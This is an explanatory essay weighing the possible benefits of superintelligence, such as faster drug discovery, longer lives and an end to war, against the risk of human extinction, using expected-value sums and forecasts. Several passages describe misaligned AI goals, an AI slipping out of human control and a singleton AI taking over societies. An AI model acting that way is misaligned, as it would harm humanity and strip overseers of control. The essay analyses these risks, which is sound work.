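# Superintelligence: Weighing the Possible Benefits Against the Danger to Humanity

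## The comparison and what goes into it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued for more than two decades about whether building one would be worth the danger. It might cure most diseases, add centuries to human lives, end poverty and help nations avoid war. It might also kill everyone, either because its goals are incompatible with human survival or because people are an obstacle to them. The ability to solve problems that no human team can solve would make the benefits possible, but it would also make the AI hard to stop if it worked towards something its makers had not intended.

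The definition above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), who counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was clever in only one narrow domain. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual could, but they are not unified enough to count as a single intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, met by an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Some writers use "AGI" and "superintelligence" almost interchangeably.

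An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. A misaligned AI may be indifferent or hostile to humans. An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight, and any harm it does is a side effect of pursuing its goals. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. A hostile AI acts against humans deliberately, as a means to something else or for its own sake. Either kind could cause an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been.

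Expected value is the usual tool for weighing a large possible benefit against a large danger. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A ticket that has a 30% chance of paying £100 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of £30.

### How the comparison took shape

Bostrom's 2003 paper closes with a short section weighing the benefits of superintelligence against its risks. The benefits he listed are an indefinite lifespan and the end of disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. The risk is that the machine might not be benevolent, either because its creators build it to serve only themselves or because well-meaning programmers get its goals wrong. A mistake in its goals could produce the paperclip factory, or a subtler failure he called a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable now but in which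 people have irreversibly lost things essential to a flourishing life.

He based his argument on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive, rather than multiplying values by probabilities. He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk. A superintelligence that went well could protect people from other threats, specifically war or terrorism with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive it and then survive superintelligence too. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimize the total risk.

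The case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology depends on the words "with great care", as some invented figures show. Suppose each technology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a successful superintelligence removes the nanotechnology risk entirely. If nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive both risks. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is only 10%. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 20%, developing nanotechnology first becomes slightly safer.

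In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) examined the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise in intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Chalmers defined superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He listed a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits, and an end to the human race and an arms race of warring machines among the potential dangers.

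Chalmers then asked how people could maximise the expected value of the world that follows, and noted that "value" is ambiguous. It can mean how good that world would be for oneself and the people one cares about, or how good it is, from a neutral standpoint, that such a world exists. If nonhuman systems replaced humanity, for example, that would plausibly be bad in the personal sense, but someone who ties the worth of a life to its intelligence and complexity could still call it good in the neutral sense. Chalmers declined to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad in either sense.

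He also differed from Bostrom on how free people are to choose whether to build superintelligence. He thought the most likely obstacles were that people might not want to build it or might actively stop others, but he doubted that these could prevent it forever. When he raised the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not block such research, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

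In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the comparison in an article for The Independent that took the film *Transcendence* as its starting point. They wrote that the eradication of war, disease and poverty "would be high on anyone's list" of benefits, whereas Chalmers had mentioned war only as a danger. Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, they wrote, but might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They called the benefits and risks "incalculable" and concluded only that far more people should be working on the problem, without addressing whether to build such an AI at all.

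### The simplest sum

A rough calculation is possible all the same. Let V0 be the worth of the future without superintelligence, and V1 its worth if superintelligence arrives and goes well. Give extinction a value of zero, and call its probability p. Building then has an expected value of (1 − p) × V1, and not building has a value of V0. The two are equal when

p = 1 − V0/V1

This is the break-even risk. Below it, building has the higher expected value; above it, not building does.

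If a good outcome is worth twice as much as life without superintelligence, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. If it is worth ten times as much, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Only the ratio matters, and raising it has less effect the higher it already is: going from ten times to a hundred times raises the break-even risk only from 90% to 99%. Whether the future would be twice as good or only slightly better therefore matters much more to the result than whether it would be wonderful or extremely wonderful. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied the same formula to years of life, with 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with a good outcome, and got a break-even risk of about 97%.

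These percentages are the levels of risk at which the danger would cancel the benefit. The actual risk still has to be estimated, and a risk just below the break-even level is not necessarily acceptable. At ten to one, the formula favours building even at a risk of 89%, when everybody dies in roughly nine cases out of ten. Many people will take that as a reason to distrust the formula, or at least its inputs. Any fault could lie in the values, the probabilities, the list of who counts, or the options considered.

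### Where the sum can go wrong

Setting extinction at zero implies that nothing worse can happen. Chalmers listed the subjugation of humans by machines among the bad outcomes, and some people would think permanent subjugation worse than death. If the bad outcome counts as −10, the good outcome as 10 and life without superintelligence as 1, the break-even risk falls from 90% to 45%. The sum also has only two outcomes, so it leaves out Bostrom's false utopia, which belongs somewhere between zero and V1.

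Treating life without superintelligence as safe makes V0 too high. Bostrom argues in the 2026 paper that there is no risk-free baseline, because about 170,000 people die every day and other technologies may cause catastrophes. If such a catastrophe has a 20% chance of wiping out the value of a future without superintelligence, V0 drops from 1 to 0.8. With V1 at 2, the break-even risk rises from 50% to 60%, provided that a successful superintelligence would remove the other danger.

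The probability p is harder to estimate than either value because there are no past superintelligences to base an estimate on. It also depends on several questions, such as whether the AI's goals would be wrong and whether it could act on them against resistance. Chalmers thought an AI could endanger humanity without bad intentions. He wrote that if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run.

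Other writers reject the picture of AI behind both p and V1. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and objects that utopians and dystopians alike treat it as something close to a separate species. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, traces the whole debate, in which machines either eliminate humanity or make it godlike, to the science fiction of the 1990s. Both were published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The history in the second paper is incomplete, since Good made his argument in 1965, and an idea with a disreputable origin can still be correct. But anyone who doubts that AI will become so powerful should lower their estimates of both the danger and the benefit. It would be a mistake to combine a sceptic's low estimate of the danger with an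 enthusiast's high estimate of the benefit. If V1 is only 1.2 times V0, the break-even risk is about 17%.

Much also depends on whose lives are counted in V0 and V1. On the existing-people view, which philosophers call person-affecting, only the interests of people now alive count. For them, V0 is a few more decades of life, and a cure for ageing would make V1 many times larger. On the impersonal view, the lives of people who may exist later count as well. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the related position of longtermists, who consider improving the far future a key moral priority and worry about existential risks because these could prevent future generations from being born. If most of the value lies in generations who would live good lives with or without superintelligence, V1 may be only slightly larger than V0. If V1 is 1.1 times V0, the break-even risk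 is 9%, compared with 90% when V1 is ten times V0.

Finally, the formula compares building now only with never building, but building later is also an option. Suppose V0 is 1, V1 is 10 and the present risk is 50%. Building now has an expected value of 5, so it beats never building and passes the break-even test. Now suppose that waiting would cut the risk to 20% but reduce the value of the good outcome from 10 to 9, because some people would die before it came. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.8 × 9, or 7.2, making it a better choice than building now.

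Delaying superintelligence has organised support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. In polling by the institute, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop it before it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It is less clear whether one country or company can choose to delay by itself. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, for example, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

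### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

The time left for choosing may be short. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that an AI better than a team of the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level close to superintelligence as defined here. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will decide how fast society is transformed. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still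 take years unless people find ways to reform them.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed considerably. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the two later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's expectations had hardly changed. They changed in November, mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical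 rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which even the most aggressive of their August models had given less than a 4% chance by then. Because one report about one company could change the forecasts this much, they could change again.

Other forecasters moved the same way, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of merely human-level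 AI before 2100 at more than half.

Mowshowitz also distinguishes several dates that people conflate when they discuss "timelines", including when an AI gains some ability, when it changes the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer alter the course of events. The gaps between these dates directly affect the sum. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about clinical trials, many of the cures in V1 would reach patients years after the arrival of the AI that discovered them. Some of the dangers would meet similar delays, but drug regulation would not delay an AI that could slip out of human control.

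## Curing disease and extending life

If superintelligence goes well, most of the benefit to people alive today would probably come from medicine. About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. A superintelligence could prevent these deaths only through treatments that work in human bodies and reach the people who need them. Extra intelligence would speed up some steps in developing a treatment far more than others.

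### How much life is at stake

Bostrom got his figure of 40 remaining years without superintelligence by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He based the 1,400 years with superintelligence on the death rate of young adults. In developed countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05–0.08% chance of dying in any year, and Bostrom uses 0.07%, or 0.0007. If the yearly chance of an event never changes, the average wait for it is one divided by that chance, just as it takes an average of six rolls of a die to get a six. Someone who kept this death rate forever would live for an average of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400, more years. The ends of his range give 2,000 and 1,250 years.

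Lifespans would vary widely around that average. Half of all people would die within about 990 years, and more than a third would live past 1,400. If all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people had this death rate, around 16,000 would die each day instead of 170,000.

The calculation assumes that medicine solves ageing itself. The chance of dying now rises steeply through adult life, and to hold it at a 20-year-old's level, treatments would have to stop that rise in the young and reverse it in the old. Curing diseases one at a time would not be enough, because a person cured of cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's heart and immune system. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, from 40 remaining years to 60, which might be the result if ageing remained unsolved. Nearly all of the 1,360-year gain therefore depends on solving ageing.

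Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because most deaths among people in their early twenties have external causes, such as accidents, which a superintelligence could also reduce. But the figure assumes that the world stays as safe as a rich country is today, and a life of that length begun in 626 would have spanned the Black Death and two world wars.

### From an idea to a patient

Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The work starts with a hypothesis about what causes a disease and where a drug could intervene. AI already helps a great deal with forming these hypotheses. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika of Google wrote in Fortune (2026) that the company's AI Co-Scientist had independently proposed hypotheses that researchers had spent years developing, including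 some about how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Those hypotheses were easy to check because the researchers already had the answers, but new ones have to be tested in a laboratory.

It can also be hard to tell how much of an idea came from the AI. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of about 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review reported in *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* that AI companies present such systems as discoverers, not as tools like a microscope. Some people object that scientific knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. Patients would not care who got the credit, but the more that people and existing tools contributed, the weaker the discovery is as evidence of what AI can do alone.

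The next step, testing a hypothesis by experiment, is harder to speed up. Cell growth and chemical reactions take time, and experiments on animals can take months. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

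Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Progress could also be faster despite a longer backlog, if laboratories are running as many experiments as before but choosing them from a better list. The results still fit the account of James Zou, a biomedical data scientist, who told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Among the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output.

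The slow steps limit how much AI can speed up research. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how far AI could accelerate science. According to a Chinese report on the study, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), AI used to its full ability could take over 27–52% of the hours researchers spend on a new project, with a median of 38%. If AI did that 38% instantly and the other 62% took as long as before, the project would finish about 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.62). A cleverer AI would not improve on this unless it could also take over some of the remaining 62%. The study's most dramatic figure, a 16-fold rise in output, applies only if AI automates the entire process.

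DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, asks what would limit science if AI did everything a scientist can do at a computer better, faster and more cheaply than people. DeBardeleben accepts that such an AI would also be better at choosing experiments and interpreting the results, which would speed up these steps, but argues that no model has access to measurements nobody has made. Simulations can rule out many candidates before laboratory testing, but researchers need experimental data to know when to trust the simulations.

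Once researchers have found a target in the body, they need a molecule that acts on it, and they can do much of the search on a computer. Nimbus Therapeutics combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and arrived at zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs.

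Most drugs that get this far still fail in people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with an alternative in hundreds or thousands of patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual success rates as about 70%, 33% and 25–30%, so a drug that enters phase 1 has a 6–7% chance of passing all three. AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, though Bilodeau warns that this advantage may not last in later trials. Raising the phase 1 rate from 70% to 90% would lift the overall chance only to about 8%, whereas doubling the phase 2 rate would lift it to about 13%. The largest gains would therefore come from a better understanding of which targets matter in a disease. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but the candidate never got beyond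 an early-stage trial.

Rentosertib has done better so far. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small and short. In September 2026 the first patient received the drug in a phase 3 trial, which will give about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. According to the trial registry, the main results are expected in October 2029. AI might shorten the wait by helping to find patients, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes systems that search health records for suitable volunteers. But directly observing how a year of treatment affects a patient's lungs would still take at least a year.

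Zasocitinib is closest to approval. In two phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, a rival pill, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide in early 2027. As of October 2026, the agency had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, and whether zasocitinib would count as the first is disputed. Nimbus's head of research rejects the term "AI-discovered" for a compound that the company identified in 2020, and the drug acts on a target that scientists already knew.

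An AI could very quickly prepare a drug's application for approval and answer a regulator's questions, but the decision would still rest with an institution that the public can hold responsible if the drug turns out to be harmful. An AI could also design a cheaper manufacturing process, but people or robots would have to build the factory. Getting the drug to patients would then depend on money, clinics and trust. Tuberculosis, for example, still kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics can cure most cases.

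### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known case for optimism is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It would do the whole job of a biologist, including analysing data, designing experiments, and directing robots or people to carry them out.

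His argument rests on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that having more talented researchers could make such discoveries come at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. And since many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers could work on them at the same time.

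He expects prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, cures for most genetic diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says he used no rigorous method to draw up this list and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

Amodei agrees with the sceptics that experiments take time, good data are scarce, living things are extremely complicated, and law and custom limit what researchers may do to people, so he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. He is more hopeful about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow in large part because they have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he expects a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

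The forecast depends heavily on that last estimate. Researchers who learn from each attempt before starting the next can make ten attempts in a decade if each takes a year, but only three if each takes three years, as rentosertib's phase 3 trial alone will. A drug that took 15 years would not be finished within the decade. Running projects in parallel helps when they are independent, but it cannot shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the last.

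Ageing is the hardest case, because its effects appear over decades. Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, so that a trial could show within months whether a treatment works. The marker would have to stay accurate even when researchers designed drugs to change it, since a drug might improve a blood test without slowing ageing. He admits that scientists could double the human lifespan within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years and not yet know it.

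His evidence for a lifespan of 150 is weaker than his evidence for faster discovery. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. But most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, rather than from slowing ageing in adults. He also mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. The same proportional gain would extend a human life of 75 years to between 94 and 113, which is still short of 150.

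A 33-year-old who lived to 150 would have 117 years left, less than a tenth of Bostrom's figure of 1,400. Amodei suggests that the gap could close if each treatment kept people alive long enough to receive the next, though he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

### Is intelligence what is missing?

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft philosophy paper from Stellenbosch University (2025), raises a more basic doubt, arguing that nobody has given good reasons to expect superintelligence to solve humanity's major problems. It treats intelligence as a range of different abilities rather than a single scale. Bats and chimpanzees, for example, are clever in different ways, each suited to its own life. Whether a superintelligence could solve a given problem would therefore depend on which abilities it had. A system with every possible ability might need so much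 computing power and time that its answers came too late, while a more limited system might lack an ability the problem required.

The paper also argues that problems such as poverty and climate change are hard because they require large numbers of self-interested people to act together. There may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone and is affordable in the time available. The paper concludes that the prospect of superintelligence does not justify substantial risks, including the risk of making climate change worse by trying to build it.

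Events have weakened the first part of this case, the paper's doubt that fluency with language would carry over to scientific creativity. DeBardeleben recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which an unreleased model had produced from about 4,000 open problems. Mathematics is easier to automate than medicine because a computer can check a proof without an experiment, but the results leave little doubt that AI can produce original and correct ideas.

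The best answer to the second part of the objection is that disease differs from climate change because a cure benefits the person who takes it, so nobody has to persuade patients to make sacrifices for others. Amodei observes that people generally use medical advances once they exist, whereas regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. When medicine needs worldwide cooperation, it sometimes gets it, as in the eradication of smallpox. The objection is stronger when the problem is getting treatment to patients, because if a million people a year die of a disease that doctors already know how to cure, a better drug may not save them.

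### What narrower AI could deliver

The comparison should count only the difference that superintelligence makes. If a narrower AI would cure a disease anyway, the cure would come with or without superintelligence, so it is no reason to accept the extra danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that stopping would also be better for the sick. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines can advance without superintelligence, they write, and narrowly focused AI can speed up the work. They accept that people would die because of a delay if superintelligence were safe, but they expect a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone, including those people. For patients who cannot wait, they recommend preserving the brain after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it. Nobody has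 ever been revived this way, so this is also a gamble, but it endangers nobody else.

Narrower tools have already achieved a lot. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and zasocitinib dates from a time when general-purpose AI was far weaker than it is now. Amodei would reply that such tools speed up single steps, while his forecast depends on an AI that can run the whole research process. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialised models for predictions within their own fields, and general language models for coding, analysis and writing.

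However, an AI could be far more capable than AlphaFold without being superintelligent. The "powerful AI" in Amodei's essay might not be far enough ahead of the best humans to count as superintelligent, so most of the benefits he lists might not require superintelligence. But millions of fast, independent copies of a Nobel-level scientist would bring many of the same dangers, so they would not be the safe alternative that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

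The slow steps in drug development also affect how much superintelligence would add. If experiments and trials determine how fast drugs are developed, an AI that was very good at biology might already produce enough ideas to keep every laboratory busy, and a much more intelligent one would gain little from having better ideas. Amodei also expects diminishing returns from greater intelligence. Superintelligence would help more if it could avoid the slow steps, for example by simulating the human body well enough to replace some trials.

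How much longer people would live with superintelligence depends above all on whether narrower AI could ever solve ageing. If narrower AI would produce the same rejuvenation treatments 30 years later, about 47% of the people now alive would live to receive them, assuming a death rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average remaining life of 40 years. Average remaining life would then be about 680 years, including the years people lived in the meantime. Superintelligence now would raise it to 1,400, a gain of about 720 years instead of 1,360. The real gain would probably be smaller still, because about half of the world's people are under 31 and most of them would live to see the later treatments. If narrower AI cured many diseases but never slowed ageing, and raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, superintelligence would still add 1,340 years.

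## Whether a superintelligence could end war

Hawking and his co-authors list the eradication of war alongside that of disease and poverty. Unlike a disease, a war begins because somebody decides to fight it. To end war, a superintelligence would have to change those decisions or take away people's power to carry them out.

### Why states fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war at all. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two states that could foresee the result would do better to agree to it without fighting. In his example, two states have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight a war that it has an even chance of winning, with the winner taking everything. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

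In general, if state A would win with probability p, the whole prize is worth 1, and war would cause the two states losses of cA and cB, both do better with any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB than by fighting. Such deals exist as long as war causes some loss. Fearon gave three reasons why leaders might still fail to reach one. They have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff. They may be unable to make their promises binding. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide, which he found the least convincing of the three.

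Fearon deliberately left out irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer for it, though he thought both mattered. AI advice might help with irrationality. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AGI might be less prone to the emotions and mental limitations that distort human decisions. But better advice about how a war will harm everyone else will not deter a ruler who expects to benefit from it.

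### What a trusted AI could change

If both states are certain of victory, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Something similar happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan was willing to compromise and knew more about both armies, but it could not correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it.

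A superintelligence that both sides trusted could inspect both armies in confidence and report only each side's odds of winning. It would achieve much less if it only carried messages between them. Fearon analysed a game in which one state makes a final demand and the other accepts or fights. He showed that letting the second state talk before the demand leaves the risk of war unchanged, because a weak state will say whatever a strong one would.

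Suppose that A makes the demand, that the odds are even, and that war would cost A $20. War would cost B either $5 or $40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. B will accept a demand of $55 in either case, because the remaining $45 is at least as much as it would expect from fighting. B will accept a demand of $90 only if its cost is $40. Demanding $90 gives A $90 half the time and a war worth $30 the other half, for an average of $60. That is more than $55, so A demands $90, and half the time there is a war. If an AI could verify B's cost, A would demand $55 when the cost was $5 and $90 when it was $40, and there would be no war.

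This would work only if both states believed that the AI was accurate and not secretly serving its builder. The AI would also need access to everything that mattered, including weapons that a state had good reason to hide. The resulting peace might still be unfair, since B hands over $90 even if its costs are high.

Knowing the odds does little to prevent war if nobody can enforce a deal. Fearon compares states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. The danger is greatest when attacking first greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If A would win 75% of the time by attacking first but only 30% of the time if B did, A would need at least $55 to hold off and B at least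 $50, so no split gives both of them enough. In this example, that happens whenever the advantage of attacking first is worth more than $40, the combined cost of the war.

A superintelligence might enforce peace by watching for preparations for war or by controlling the weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. It also suggests that a country could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, which could seize or destroy them if the country broke its word. Such arrangements would have to survive attempts to retrain, deceive or overpower the enforcer, including by a state that had become far stronger since signing. They could also make threats more binding, and Rendall and colleagues expect AI commitments to create opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation.

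*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI could improve lie detection enough to show whether leaders mean to keep their treaties. That would help expose bluffs, but a leader who is sincere today may change course later or lose office.

Disputes over things that states cannot divide may be easier to settle than they look. States can offer money or concessions on another issue, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. A superintelligence might find trades that human negotiators miss, and if it made everyone rich, states would have less reason to fight over resources. But the obstacle is often political. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but Fearon says this would have broken too many conventions to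 be workable at home. A clever compromise over a holy city would face the same difficulty.

### Three kinds of peace

If AI only advised and mediated, states would remain independent and could ignore it. This would limit freedom the least, but it would not restrain a government that expected to gain by breaking its promises. It might not require superintelligence, so narrower AI could provide some of the benefit.

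Agreements that AI verified and enforced would go further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on competition between states over AI, proposes AI-assisted inspections. States would have to give up some secrecy for inspections and much more for enforcement, because an AI that could punish a great power for breaking a treaty could probably also force it to do other things. Limiting the AI to purely defensive weapons would reduce this danger if the limit held. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely at present to give up its sovereignty in such a fundamental way.

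A single dominant power would remove all of Fearon's causes of war, because no other state could fight it. That power could be a country with a superintelligence or the superintelligence itself. *The Singleton Paradox* uses "singleton" for an AI that takes over central decision-making for whole societies. Such an AI might free humanity from war, or it might trigger a catastrophic war between those who have one and those trying to build one.

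Under this peace, everyone else would lose the ability to refuse. People who live under a tyranny today can sometimes flee abroad or get help from another country, and soldiers can disobey orders to shoot. None of this would be possible if one power ruled everywhere and machines did its policing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. If such a peace lasted for ever, it could itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died in establishing it.

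A benevolent ruler would still need people to accept it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, people willingly hand power to virtuous superintelligences. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects that its supporters have not thought hard enough about how the world would move from human rule to AI rule. According to Torres, almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over. That is rhetoric, not a poll result, but a few opposed governments with nuclear weapons would be enough to start a war.

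### How the race could start a war

States might fight before the handover. Suppose two states will divide the $100 next year. Today the odds are even, so fighting is worth $30 to each. If A builds a superintelligence first, its chance of winning will rise to 95%. Fighting would then be worth 0.05 × 100 − 20, or −$15, to B, so B would have to settle for nothing. A would promise B $40 to prevent an attack now, because it would keep $60 instead of the $30 it could expect from a war. But nothing would force A to pay next year, so B does better to attack today.

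This is Fearon's explanation of preventive war. Even if the declining state expects no attack, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Fearon points to 1914, when fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk a war. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift of power, behind all the commitment problems that Fearon described. It is hard to think of a larger or faster shift than one country gaining a superintelligence before anyone else.

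Patell and Guest explain why the leading country would struggle to reassure its rivals. It could gain far more by dominating them than it would lose from any penalty it had agreed to, and its intentions might change once it had the power. The rivals would be easier to reassure if they already doubted that the leader could dominate them, or that it wanted to. They might then need only somewhat more confidence to decide against war.

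The race could also make bluffing and miscalculation more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning. Governments short of time in a crisis might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping the peace through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The threat of sabotage would deter states from making such a bid. They model the proposal on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could retaliate.

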